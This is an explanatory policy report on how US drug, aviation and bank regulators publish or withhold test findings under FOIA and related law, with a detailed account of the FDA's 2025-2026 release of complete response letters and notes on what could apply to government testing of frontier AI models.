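# How drug, aviation and bank regulators publish test findings, and what could apply to frontier AI

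## What regulators learn from testing, and the law on publishing it

Governments examine medicines, airliners, banks and, in the last few years, frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Officials often learn things that the public does not know, such as that a drug failed in one of its trials or that a bank would run short of capital in a bad recession. These conclusions are findings, as distinct from the data that the company supplied. Each field has its own rules on whether outsiders can read them. In the United States, a general law on government records also affects what every federal regulator can publish.

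### Three kinds of examination

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and a new airliner cannot carry passengers until an aviation authority approves its design by issuing a type certificate. The company does most of the testing and submits the results. The regulator checks them, asks for more, and then approves or rejects the product. Companies hand over a lot of information because they can't sell the product without approval.

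A bank stress test examines a firm that is already operating rather than a product awaiting approval. The regulator takes data on the bank's loans and investments, which the law requires the bank to supply, assumes a severe recession, and calculates how much capital (the cushion that absorbs losses) the bank would have left. The result can affect how much capital the bank must hold.

Government tests of AI models have mostly depended on developers' agreement. A developer gives a public body access to a model, often before release, and the body's testers look for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Two of the main testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, which has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. In a purely voluntary test, the developer can release the model whatever the testers find. It can also decline to take part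 next time, whereas a drug company that dislikes what the FDA publishes still has to deal with the FDA again.

### What is in the regulator's file

After an examination, a regulator's file may contain four kinds of material. The first is the company's data, such as trial results, engineering drawings or loan records. The second is the regulator's own analysis of the product or firm. The third is the decision, which might be a certificate, an approval, or a complete response letter, in which the FDA explains why it cannot approve a drug in its present form. The fourth is the test method, which might be a recession scenario, a set of questions for an AI model, or an aircraft maker's means of compliance, its way of showing that a design meets a requirement.

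The reasons for secrecy depend on what would be published. Competitors could copy the data. Officials may write less frankly if they expect their memos to be published. A bank that knows the exact formula in advance can arrange its books to fit it, and a developer can train a model on leaked test questions. The case for secrecy is weakest for the decision itself, though a company that has been turned down may well prefer to keep that private.

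Much of the litigation arises because real documents mix all this together. In a single memo, a reviewer quotes the company's figures to dispute them and describes the method along the way.

### The Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, requires agencies to publish some records without a request. *Freedom of Information Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), explains that agencies must print certain items in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and post others online. Most test records become public only if someone requests them. The agency must then release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Deepa Varadarajan's *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024) explains that a requester can appeal a refusal and then sue, and that the judge considers the matter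 afresh, with the burden on the agency to justify withholding the record. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate.

Under a 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), an agency may withhold information covered by an exemption only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* reproduces the text. Five of the nine exemptions matter for test findings.

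Exemption 1 covers information that the government has classified for national defense or foreign policy. An explanatory sheet in a file posted by U.S. Right to Know (2023) lists the subjects that may be classified, including "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to national security" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. A finding about an AI model's use in weapons work could plausibly fit, but sensitivity alone is not enough. *Overview of Exemptions*, a page from the federal Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau (TTB), quotes the statute's requirement that the record be "in fact properly classified".

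Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that other statutes keep secret. Such a statute must either leave the agency no discretion over withholding or set criteria for it. There are "literally hundreds" of these statutes, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3*. The foreseeable-harm rule does not apply to this exemption. If Congress wanted to seal a whole class of test results, the direct way would be to pass such a statute.

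Exemption 5 protects memos within and between agencies that would be privileged in a lawsuit. According to the explainer *FOIA Exemptions*, this often means advice, recommendations and opinions given before a decision. In a typical case, reported in FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions Mar. 1, 2024* (2024), a judge upheld the Interior Department's decision to withhold its staff's discussion of how to answer a permit applicant's white paper. The exemption generally does not cover final decisions or plain facts, so an agency can withhold a reviewer's doubts more easily than the measurements that prompted them.

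Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers matters "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports that an agency supervising financial institutions writes or uses. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 8*, a chapter of its FOIA guide, quotes an appeals court calling the exemption's scope "particularly broad". Banking is the only industry described here with its own exemption. A long dispute over the bank HSBC is now testing the exemption's limits. Journalists asked for a thousand-page report by an independent monitor on HSBC's controls against money laundering. In March 2024 an appeals court sent the case back because neither the government nor the lower court had fully addressed foreseeable harm from disclosure. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Leopold v. DOJ*, sided with neither party in March 2025 and later ruled for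 the government. The journalists appealed again, and the Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce have filed a brief supporting secrecy, *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ*.

### Exemption 4: whose information is it?

Companies rely most on Exemption 4. It protects trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and that an agency obtained "from a person." A corporation counts as a person for this purpose, but the federal government does not.

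The trade secret category is narrow. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that has shaped much of FOIA law, treats information as a trade secret only if it is directly linked to the process of making the product. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, another chapter of the guide, cites a 2001 ruling in which the court held that an airbag's features and performance are not trade secrets because they concern the end product. Performance data can still qualify as confidential commercial information, and most disputes are about that category.

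Whether Exemption 4 applies depends partly on where the information came from. In 1969 a federal court in New York considered data from hearing aid tests that the Veterans Administration had run with its own staff and equipment. The agency had obtained only the hearing aids from outside, so Exemption 4 did not cover the test data. The decision is over fifty years old and comes from a trial court, but it is the closest precedent in the guide for a government laboratory testing someone else's product.

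The law is less clear when officials' findings draw on company material. Summaries and reformulations of a company's information stay protected, and training slides from the Department of Justice apply this to inspections and audits. In 1999 a Washington trial court ruled that an agency audit was not protected, because it was more than a summary of what the audited party had supplied. Later rulings favor companies. In 2004 an appeals court protected even the notes that government inspectors made on the weight, color and sugar content of a firm's raisins. In the 737 MAX case of 2023, which the Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* summarizes, the D.C. Circuit let the aviation regulator redact its own comments because they would have revealed Boeing's information. An agency therefore has a stronger legal case for publishing the results of its own tests than for publishing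 its comments on a company's tests.

### Argus Leader and the end of competitive harm

For decades the main dispute was over what "confidential" meant. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if releasing it would probably impair the government's ability to get such information in future, or cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position. In 1992 the same court limited this test to information that companies had to hand over. Commercial information that a company gave voluntarily was easier to protect, because the company only had to show that it did not customarily make the information public.

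The Supreme Court ended the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* (2019), a newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture for the names and addresses of all stores in the food-stamp program and the amount each redeemed in benefits per year. The Department of Agriculture released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts. It first relied on Exemption 3 and lost on appeal, then turned to Exemption 4. After a two-day trial, the district court found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade group appealed instead.

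In June 2019 the Supreme Court ruled for the grocers, six to three. It found that "confidential" ordinarily meant "private" or "secret" in 1966, with no requirement of competitive harm. Information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

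Justice Breyer, in partial dissent, thought the old test too strict but wanted proof of "genuine harm" to the economic or business interests of the information's owner. He argued that FOIA exists partly to let the public probe how officials deal with companies, and that it should not fail just because both prefer secrecy. The majority replied that Congress had sought a "workable balance" and that companies need assurances to cooperate and supply information, as the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* records. Breyer's worry seems well founded for compulsory testing, where the regulator gets the data anyway, but the majority's point is stronger where a company can decline to take part. The ruling also changed less for voluntary tests than its reputation suggests, because the D.C. Circuit had given voluntary submissions much the same protection since 1992.

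Under the Justice Department's guidance, if an agency tells companies beforehand that it will publish a kind of information, that information loses its confidential character when they submit it. Several trial courts have agreed. A regulator is therefore in a much stronger position if it adopts a publication rule before companies submit anything than if it decides to publish afterwards. In a voluntary scheme, however, a developer that reads such a notice may decline to submit its model.

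### An argument for narrowing the exemption

Varadarajan regards *Argus Leader* as a mistake because it defers so heavily to a firm's own habits of secrecy, but argues that courts can limit the damage without a new statute by applying the word "commercial" strictly. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit considered whether the government could withhold the names of companies that supplied the drug pentobarbital for federal executions. The government argued that the suppliers might lose business because of the publicity. The court answered that information must be commercial in itself, and that bad publicity does not make it so. A New York court used similar reasoning in 2021 when it refused to treat customer complaints about the effects of Juul's e-cigarettes as commercial information.

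Her other option is the foreseeable-harm rule of 2016. *Argus Leader* did not discuss it, because the newspaper's request was older than the rule. One trial court has held that the rule adds nothing to Exemption 4, because the exemption protects confidentiality itself, which any release destroys. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, disagreed in *Seife v. FDA* (2022), holding that to withhold a record the agency must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. That restores part of the harm requirement the Supreme Court removed, though the harm need not be substantial.

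The argument is legally sound within limits, but the requester in *Seife* lost. He was a science writer who wanted trial records for a muscular dystrophy drug that the FDA had approved over the objections of several of its reviewers. The court accepted that release would harm the manufacturer, and added that FOIA has no exception for cases where disclosure might serve public health. Varadarajan's reading therefore helps most with findings that would merely embarrass a company, and much less with detailed data that a rival could use. A 2019 Senate bill to restore the older test failed.

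### How a company can stop a release

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to. The requirement comes from the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that forbids federal employees to disclose a very wide range of business information unless some law authorizes them. Before 2019 the D.C. Circuit treated the Act as at least as broad as Exemption 4, so an agency had to withhold anything that exemption covered unless another law or regulation allowed release. *Argus Leader* then widened the exemption, and courts have not settled whether the Act widened with it, which gives officials in doubt a reason to redact.

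Under *Executive Order 12600* (Reagan, 1987), agencies must also notify companies before releasing their sensitive information in answer to a FOIA request. Agencies must let companies mark information as sensitive when they submit it, and give them a reasonable period to object after the notice. If the agency overrules an objection, it must explain why in writing a reasonable number of days before the release date. Agencies can skip the notice where another law requires disclosure or, subject to some safeguards, where a rule adopted after public comment already names the narrow class of records for release.

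The company can use the days before release to file what lawyers call a reverse FOIA suit. The Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA* traces these suits to *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gives a company its own right to block disclosure. The company must instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, and it usually argues that release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. The company bears the burden of proof. The judge normally considers only the agency's record, and the agency's forecast of the consequences need only be as plausible as the company's. Agencies do lose when they don't respond to a company's evidence, and a court issued a permanent injunction against NASA for that reason.

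The rules courts apply thus favour publication, both when an agency refuses a request and when it overrules a company's objection. In practice, though, redaction is the safe choice for an official, and a lawsuit can delay a release even if it fails. A regulator that settles its publication rules in advance avoids much of this pressure.

### Five questions for each regulator

Five questions allow a more useful comparison of regulators than "transparency" in general, because one regulator may publish its decisions promptly but make its reasons hard to find, while another does the reverse. The questions apply to drugs, aircraft, banks and AI models alike. Does the regulator publish data, analysis, its decision, its method, or some mixture? When does it publish, and is that early enough for anyone to act on the findings? Are the findings in the regulator's words or the company's? Who decides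 the redactions, and can anyone challenge them? What happens to findings against the product, especially when the company withdraws it or the regulator rejects it?

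## The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA turns down a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter. For decades outsiders could read such a letter only if the FDA later approved the drug, so they learned only about problems that companies had solved. In 2025 the FDA began to publish letters for unapproved drugs too. It did so without first changing its regulations, and the policy has been unstable since.

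### What a letter contains and why it stayed secret

At the end of a round of review, the FDA writes the letter, describing each deficiency and in some cases recommending a remedy, such as a new trial. In a July 2025 announcement, the FDA said the usual reasons were safety and efficacy, manufacturing, and bioequivalence (whether two versions of a drug behave the same way in the body). *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), a client note from the law firm Debevoise, says many letters combine several of these. The company can fix the problems and apply again, or give up.

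Two regulations govern what the FDA may reveal about an application it has not approved: 21 CFR 314.430, which dates from 1985 and covers drugs, and 21 CFR 601.51, which covers biologics (medicines that come from living material, such as vaccines and gene therapies). *CRLs Today, (Potential) Lawsuits Tomorrow* (Dickos, Butler and Wicks, 2025) explains how they work. If nobody has publicly disclosed or acknowledged an application, the FDA may not reveal that it exists. If the application is public knowledge, the FDA still may not release the data in it before approval. The Commissioner, who heads the agency, may however publish a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data when the public has "a specific pending issue" to consider, usually a meeting of one of the FDA's committees of outside advisers.

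Approval lifts most of these restrictions. A statute requires the FDA to post its review documents for certain newly approved products, and the agency releases redacted copies of any earlier rejection letters with them. If the company abandons the drug, the letter remains unpublished.

Two criminal statutes also apply: the Trade Secrets Act and a provision of the main food and drug law that protects secret methods and processes. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025), another law firm's note, therefore warns that the FDA might not be free to publish the letters even if it rewrote its regulations. Marty Makary, the Commissioner who began the releases, answered that private commercial information belongs to the applicant but that "the deliberations of agency scientists are not the property of the drug's sponsor." The distinction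 makes sense, but the raisin and 737 MAX rulings suggest that relying on it in court would be risky.

### The 2010 proposal

Makary's idea dates back to at least May 2010, when an FDA task force under Joshua Sharfstein, then the agency's principal deputy commissioner, published 21 proposals for greater openness. The thirteenth, reproduced in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015), was that the FDA should publish complete response letters and refuse-to-file letters at the time it issues them. The FDA sends a refuse-to-file letter when a company's application is too incomplete to review.

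The task force expected publishing the letters to help patients learn whether and when a treatment might arrive, doctors learn about possible unapproved uses of existing drugs, and investors direct research money better. As Ropes & Gray explain, it excluded letters on generic drugs and label changes because they would tell the public little about safety or efficacy. It also excluded letters on manufacturing changes because they contain so many trade secrets that little would be left after redaction. The task force acknowledged that the FDA might need new regulations, and possibly a new statute, to publish any letters.

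Companies disagreed about releasing the letters. Bausch+Lomb warned that release would reveal confidential trial designs, while GSK supported it if the FDA withheld details that would do real competitive harm, according to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Others argued that release without the applicant's permission would be illegal, according to Gaffney (2015) in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*.

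The FDA never adopted the proposal, and legal risk is one likely reason. After leaving office, Scott Gottlieb, who ran the agency from 2017 to 2019, blamed a lack of staff to redact the letters and wrote that industry's objections had never been the issue. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes his post.

### What companies left out

Because the letters were secret, the public depended on what companies chose to announce. Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, and five agency colleagues had access to the letters, so they could compare them with the companies' announcements. Their study, *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, appeared in the medical journal *The BMJ* in 2015.

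Lurie's team studied all 61 applications (48 for drugs and 13 for biologics) that received a first complete response letter from the FDA's drug center between August 2008 and June 2013. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Pharma needs to be more upfront about FDA drug rejections* (2015), the researchers looked for matching press releases on company websites, through search engines and in the database of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. They then split every letter and press release into separate statements, sorted these into seven broad subjects and 64 narrower ones, and checked which of the FDA's points the company had disclosed. A point counted as disclosed if the press release covered the same issue, even in less detail.

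| What the FDA wrote | Number in the letters | Number the companies mentioned | Share mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements of deficiencies | 687 | 93 | 14% |
| Efficacy concerns | 191 | 30 | 16% |
| Safety concerns | 150 | 22 | 15% |
| Calls for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 | 59% |
| Higher death rate among treated patients | 7 | 1 | 14% |

For 11 of the 61 letters, the company issued no press release. For another 13, it issued one that matched nothing in the letter. Two figures that the FDA often quotes from the study follow from the table. Companies left out about 85% of the safety and efficacy concerns (289 of 341) and about 40% of the calls for a new trial (13 of 32). Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) suggests that companies disclosed calls for a trial more often than other points because these let them present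 the rejection as a problem with a clear way forward.

Karst and Torrente, who write on a blog about FDA law, complained that the researchers had counted all the FDA's reasons without asking which were material, meaning that they would matter to an investor. They also called the article advocacy by "a hardly unbiased agency" that resented having to stay silent while applicants criticized it. The point about materiality weakens the 14% figure, because the letters averaged about eleven statements and nobody would expect a press release to cover every one. It weakens the last two rows of the table much less. A demand for another clinical trial can delay a company by years, and a higher death rate among treated patients is important by any standard.

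In its July 2025 announcement, the FDA wrote that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons for rejection, which goes further than the study showed. Lurie had said that the statements companies made were typically accurate but incomplete, so the study is evidence of omission, and the letters it covered are now more than a decade old. Reuters Health reported that publicly traded companies, which may have to tell investors about a rejection, were more likely to issue a press release and matched more of the FDA's points.

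Companies seem to have disclosed even less about refuse-to-file letters. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, a later study, found that applicants had not made 84.5% of these letters public and had disclosed only 5.4% of the FDA's reasons.

### Releases and pauses, 2025 to 2026

On July 10, 2025, the FDA posted more than 200 complete response letters, dated 2020 to 2024, in its online database, openFDA, and called this "radical transparency". All the letters concerned drugs since approved, and nearly all had already appeared in the review documents for those drugs, as Ropes & Gray pointed out. The new part was having them in one place, which Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Shifting Stance on Public Disclosure* (2025) still describes as important for drug developers. When reporters questioned how much was new, Makary promised on television that future releases would be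 "real-time".

The FDA made a larger change in September 2025, when it published 89 letters that only the agency and the companies had been able to read. All concerned applications that were pending or that the company had withdrawn. The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them and to release older ones on abandoned drugs in batches. It would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details but leave in the companies' names. It cited as its authority a 2025 executive order telling agencies to release scientific information that affects important public or private decisions. But an executive order does not amend a regulation, and the FDA had neither proposed a change to 314.430 and 601.51 nor asked for public comment.

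By spring 2026 the database held more than 300 letters. In its April 3 budget request, the FDA asked Congress for explicit power to disclose safety and efficacy deficiencies described in the letters. Amanda Conti, an analyst at the research firm AgencyIQ, said the request could mean the FDA feared it did not already have that authority, according to Eglovitch's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law, hinder discussion with sponsors* (2026).

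On April 20 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition, a formal request that anyone can make to the FDA, on behalf of a drug company it did not name. The FDA stopped releasing the letters within days, but there was no official public confirmation until July, when Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* quoted a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department as saying that the agency had "temporarily paused" publication in April. By then Makary had left, in May, and Kyle Diamantas was the agency's acting head.

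The FDA ended the pause almost as soon as the department had confirmed it, posting a new batch of letters on July 10, 2026. The batch included a rejection that the Chinese company Hengrui had announced the same day. Fierce Biotech counted 14 letters, while BioCentury's *FDA resumes CRL releases, citing 'commitment to transparency'* (2026) reported 16.

That month the FDA also listed a new regulation among its plans, with a first draft due in October 2026. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* that the rule would end the "longstanding presumption" that the mere existence of an application is confidential, and would give the Commissioner more discretion to publish letters. The FDA would still redact trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details. Agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years, and a proposed rule has no effect until the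 agency has considered comments and issued a final version.

In *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), the FDA's October 2 plan for the coming year, a senior official wrote that the agency meant to be "as forthcoming as possible" about the scientific basis for its decisions. Studna (2026) reported in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development* that the plan treats publishing the letters as standing practice. Six weeks later, on November 12, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that publication seemed to have stopped again. The FDA also appeared to have paused a fast-track review program that Makary had also started.

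The FDA has promised to release rejection letters promptly, but as of early December 2026 it appears not to be doing so, and no regulation requires it to. The publication of letters on drugs that win approval is more secure, because the FDA was publishing those long before 2025.

### The case against release, and the replies

BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters* reports that the unnamed company formally asked only that the FDA warn a company before publishing its letter, allow ten days for objections, and explain in writing any decision to publish anyway. Companies already get this kind of notice when someone requests their records under the Freedom of Information Act. But by the end of the petition, Covington's lawyers called the releases unlawful and urged the FDA to stop them immediately.

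The petitioners' best evidence concerns applications that had been secret. When they checked, the database held 127 letters on unapproved applications. In at least 61 cases the rejection had not been public before, and in at least 36 neither had the application, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices*. If the count is right, the FDA broke its own regulations in those 36 cases by revealing that the applications existed.

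Supporters of release reply that few applications are secret. The FDA stated in October that companies or third parties already disclose about 96% of filings for novel drugs and biologics. RAPS's *Advocacy group calls for greater transparency at FDA* reports that Lurie and a co-author, Ulrich, use a similar admission by the agency to argue that it should acknowledge every application. But the FDA's figure leaves only about 4% undisclosed, while 36 out of 127 is 28%. The two figures probably count different things, since many applications are not for novel products, but the 96% figure still isn't a reliable guide to the applications the FDA rejects. The agency must also follow its regulations even if they protect few companies.

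Covington's lawyers add that the FDA changed course without admitting it, explaining why, or considering that companies had relied on the old policy. Courts can strike down an agency's decision on those grounds under the Administrative Procedure Act. Dickos and Butler, who predicted much of this criticism in 2025, write in *CRL Release Update* (2026) that it would be irresponsible for the FDA to ignore it. *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?* (Kroetsch, 2026) defends the releases but accepts that the legal concerns are genuine.

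The argument about competition is more contested. According to Covington, a published letter gives rivals a "roadmap" to approval because they can avoid mistakes that the applicant paid to discover. The FDA had similarly promoted the releases as a way for developers to avoid common missteps. Covington's lawyers used this against the agency, arguing that the more a letter helps competitors, the more it harms the company that received it.

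Kroetsch answers that the useful part of a letter is the FDA's reasoning, which doesn't belong to the applicant. The company keeps its patents, its period of exclusive rights over its data, and its manufacturing knowledge. Much of the "trial and error" that Covington wants to protect happens in clinical trials, and rivals who can't learn from a failed trial may enroll more volunteers in a similar one. Kroetsch notes that Congress faced a similar choice over the public registry of clinical trials, and that companies' fears about competition did not prevail. Secrecy also favors large firms, which have private collections of FDA correspondence that newcomers lack.

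It is unclear whether publication would discourage research overall. Kroetsch found little evidence that applies directly, though he would be surprised if openness reduced innovation. The legal objections are harder for him to answer. Covington's lawyers argue that the FDA's advice is "inextricably linked" to the confidential material it discusses, and Kroetsch admits they may be right. The FDA develops many of its standards one application at a time, so its general policy is hard to separate from the facts of each case. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Argus Leader* also helps the companies, because they have customarily kept these letters private. The planned rule would strengthen the FDA's legal position, because companies would know before they apply that the agency may publish its reasons.

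Covington's lawyers also argue that the letters could mislead the public and cause "unjustified concerns" about drugs that the FDA later approves. A letter gives only the agency's view, whereas the company presents its own case at an advisory committee meeting. Kroetsch sees no reason to withhold true information because some readers might misunderstand it. A company can also publish its reply.

Another worry is that publication will make both the FDA and companies less frank. Dickos, Butler and Wicks ask whether officials will soften or blur their criticism if they know it will be public. Eva Temkin, a lawyer who spoke at an industry meeting in June 2026, said she was already seeing "a lot of retrenchment" by companies in meetings with the FDA, because they feared that it would publish the minutes next. That is one lawyer's impression, but the mechanism is plausible. The regulatory consultant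 Steven Grossman told BioSpace that companies and officials would both write differently for a while and then settle down. The fear of vaguer letters seems partly overdone, because an applicant needs to know exactly what to fix and will press the FDA if a letter is unclear. The risk is greater for minutes of meetings held before a decision, because people use those meetings to try out ideas.

The remaining request, for advance notice, seems fair, and Covington's lawyers suggest that it would save the agency work. Dickos and Butler doubt this, since officials would still have to propose the redactions and then argue about them. Kroetsch objects that companies would fight hardest to remove the FDA's reasoning, which is the part most worth publishing. Notice would also give a company time to sue before the release, though Dickos and Butler point out that a public lawsuit is an awkward way to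 keep an application secret.

### One disputed letter

One of Covington's examples illustrates the argument over what counts as confidential. It is a ten-page letter in which the FDA refused to approve Stealth BioTherapeutics' elamipretide, a treatment for Barth syndrome, a very rare genetic disorder. The FDA had already publicly posted over 200 pages on the drug and its effects before an advisory committee met to discuss it, and the refusal came later, according to Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency*.

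Stealth had submitted two kinds of evidence. One was a randomized trial comparing the drug with a placebo, for which the FDA reported p-values of 0.97 and 0.89 in its letter. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug had no effect, and researchers normally look for a figure below 0.05. We would expect results like Stealth's from a drug that did nothing, although a small trial can also miss a real effect. The FDA also had doubts about the trial's endpoints, the outcomes Stealth had chosen to measure.

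The other evidence compared treated patients with people outside the trial. The FDA found "significant limitations" in this comparison. The two groups may have differed from the start, a problem known as selection bias. Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing people with similar propensity scores, which estimate how likely each person was to receive the treatment, given their characteristics. The FDA found fault with how the study applied this method.

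Covington complains that the FDA published the p-values, the doubts about endpoints and the criticism of the outside comparison. In the released letters, the FDA usually removes much of the detail on manufacturing and product quality but leaves most of its clinical and statistical criticism, along with the names of the company and the drug. In the September 2025 batch, it also removed the names of the officials who had signed. It cited Exemption 4, but Dickos, Butler and Wicks saw no plausible basis for that, since a government official's name isn't the applicant's secret.

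*FDA and Improved Transparency* dismisses Covington's examples as routine statistics that no company can own. That is largely right for the Stealth letter. Any trained statistician would worry about selection bias in such a comparison, and rivals could have learned a great deal from the 200 pages already online. Soon after rejecting the drug, the FDA granted it accelerated approval, a quicker route to market. Under the old practice the letter would normally have become public then anyway, so early release mainly changed the timing.

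Deciding what to redact may be harder for other letters. One reader of *FDA and Improved Transparency* suggested the case of a drug that works in an entirely new way, where the FDA comments on the company's choice of biomarker, a biological measurement that stands in for a patient's health. If nobody else has thought of using that measurement, the FDA's criticism would reveal the company's idea, and officials would have reason to redact it. A rule that makes all clinical criticism public, or keeps all of it secret, will therefore be wrong for some letters.

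The September 2025 batch included the FDA's rejection of Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Capricor said that it had received no warning and that the FDA had misinterpreted its efficacy data, Fierce Biotech reported. Readers could then weigh the company's account against the agency's, which they could not have done when only the company was speaking. But Capricor had to respond after the letter was already public. A few days' notice would let a company prepare a reply for publication alongside the letter, and the FDA could give that notice without letting the company delay the release.

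### What companies now tell investors

Because the letters were secret, a company could describe its own rejection with little risk of being contradicted. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace about one company that kept saying it needed more clarity on what the FDA wanted. When she obtained the letter and the meeting minutes, she found that the FDA had been clear and consistent.

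Baral's impression is that companies have become more forthcoming since the releases began, though she knew of no formal study. When the FDA rejected Disc Medicine's drug for a rare blood disorder in February 2026, Disc published the letter with its own announcement. No company in Lurie's sample had released its letter, as The BMJ (2015) noted. One example and an analyst's impression do not prove a trend, but someone could now test for one by repeating the 2015 comparison on letters from after September 2025.

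The legal incentives point the same way. In April 2026, Debevoise advised companies to assume that any letter would become public and to write their statements to investors accordingly. Shareholders who sue for securities fraud can compare a company's optimistic press release with the FDA's letter. Old letters also carry a risk, because investors may revisit what a company said years earlier about a drug it later dropped. McDermott's *How CRL publication could reshape sponsor disclosures* adds that the SEC might start checking companies' statements against the letters.

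In August 2026 the SEC signed an agreement with the FDA under which the FDA may share nonpublic information about products and companies. The SEC can use this information when it reviews company filings, investigates or sues, according to Studna. Such an arrangement can deter false statements to investors even while the letters stay secret, so the SEC may no longer need publication for that purpose. The arrangement also avoids most of the dispute over competitors, but it does not help patients, doctors or other drug developers.

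Even in published letters, redactions leave room for competing accounts. TD Cowen's Joe Thome pointed out that a single letter may not capture years of discussion, particularly if the FDA changed its policy during that time. The minutes of those discussions remain private. Releasing letters only intermittently also weakens their effect on companies, because a firm that expects its letter to stay secret has less reason to be careful.

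### Proposals for steadier release

Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and her co-authors proposed a more orderly system for publishing the letters in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* in 2026. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes their plan, which borrows from the European Medicines Agency. The FDA would commit, in guidance or a regulation, to posting each letter within a set time after sending it. It would also adopt written standards for redaction and keep a log of updates. If redactions made a letter unreadable, officials would publish a short, neutral summary of why they had not approved the drug.

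Under the plan, companies would get notice, but on stricter terms than Covington's client wanted. An applicant would have to identify each proposed redaction by page and line and explain why the passage was a trade secret or confidential commercial information. The FDA would make the final decision. This partly addresses Kroetsch's fear that companies would try to black out everything useful, because a blanket claim of confidentiality would not be enough, though a determined company could still sue.

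Lenarczyk regards the deadline, the log and the summaries as mainly a matter of workflow and resources. Older letters on abandoned drugs would take more effort, so the authors suggest a pilot that starts with the applications of greatest public interest. Gottlieb blamed a lack of staff for the FDA's failure to publish, and the agency lost records staff in the 2025 cuts, although it later rehired some. A fixed deadline without enough reviewers could lead to careless or heavy redactions.

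Advocates and industry lawyers disagree about how much the law has to change first. CSPI (2026), an advocacy group's report on openness at the FDA, makes 32 recommendations, including the release of these letters. It concludes that none definitely needs a new statute, though clearer statutes would help with half of them. By the end of September 2027, Congress is due to renew the law under which drug companies pay fees for FDA reviews, and it could clarify the statutes then.

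Until Congress or the FDA acts, the neutral summaries may be the easiest of these ideas to defend. Existing regulations let the Commissioner release a summary of safety and effectiveness data once an application is public knowledge. Ropes & Gray doubt that the full text of a letter could count as such a summary. The FDA would still have to point to a "specific pending issue" for the public to consider, and a general wish for openness might not be enough.

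## FDA advisory committee briefings and approval packages

The FDA also publishes its own analysis of a drug in two cases. If it consults an advisory committee of outside experts before deciding on the drug, it posts a briefing document containing its analysis shortly before the committee's public meeting. If it approves the drug, it posts its staff's reviews afterwards. If it rejects the drug without consulting a committee, it publishes neither.

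### Why the meeting is open

An FDA advisory committee is a panel of people from outside the agency, mostly doctors and scientists, with some members who represent patients, consumers or industry. The committee usually votes on the FDA's questions, but the FDA does not have to follow the result. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 law on the government's use of outside advisers, opens committee meetings to the public and requires agencies to make public whatever they give the committee, except material exempt under the Freedom of Information Act.

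The FDA keeps unapproved drug applications secret, but it relies on the "specific pending issue" exception in its drug regulation to release advisory committee materials. It announced that from January 2000 it would release materials for drug meetings under this exception, either before or at the meeting.

*Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), an FDA guidance document for companies, states that the agency aims to post its own briefing document and the company's together, no later than two full business days before the committee's discussion. Under this guidance, the FDA normally publishes summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, the trial protocols, and the statistical analyses. It normally withholds raw data, manufacturing processes, suppliers' names and formulation details that are not on the label. Committee members receive everything, but they may not discuss the withheld parts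 in open session.

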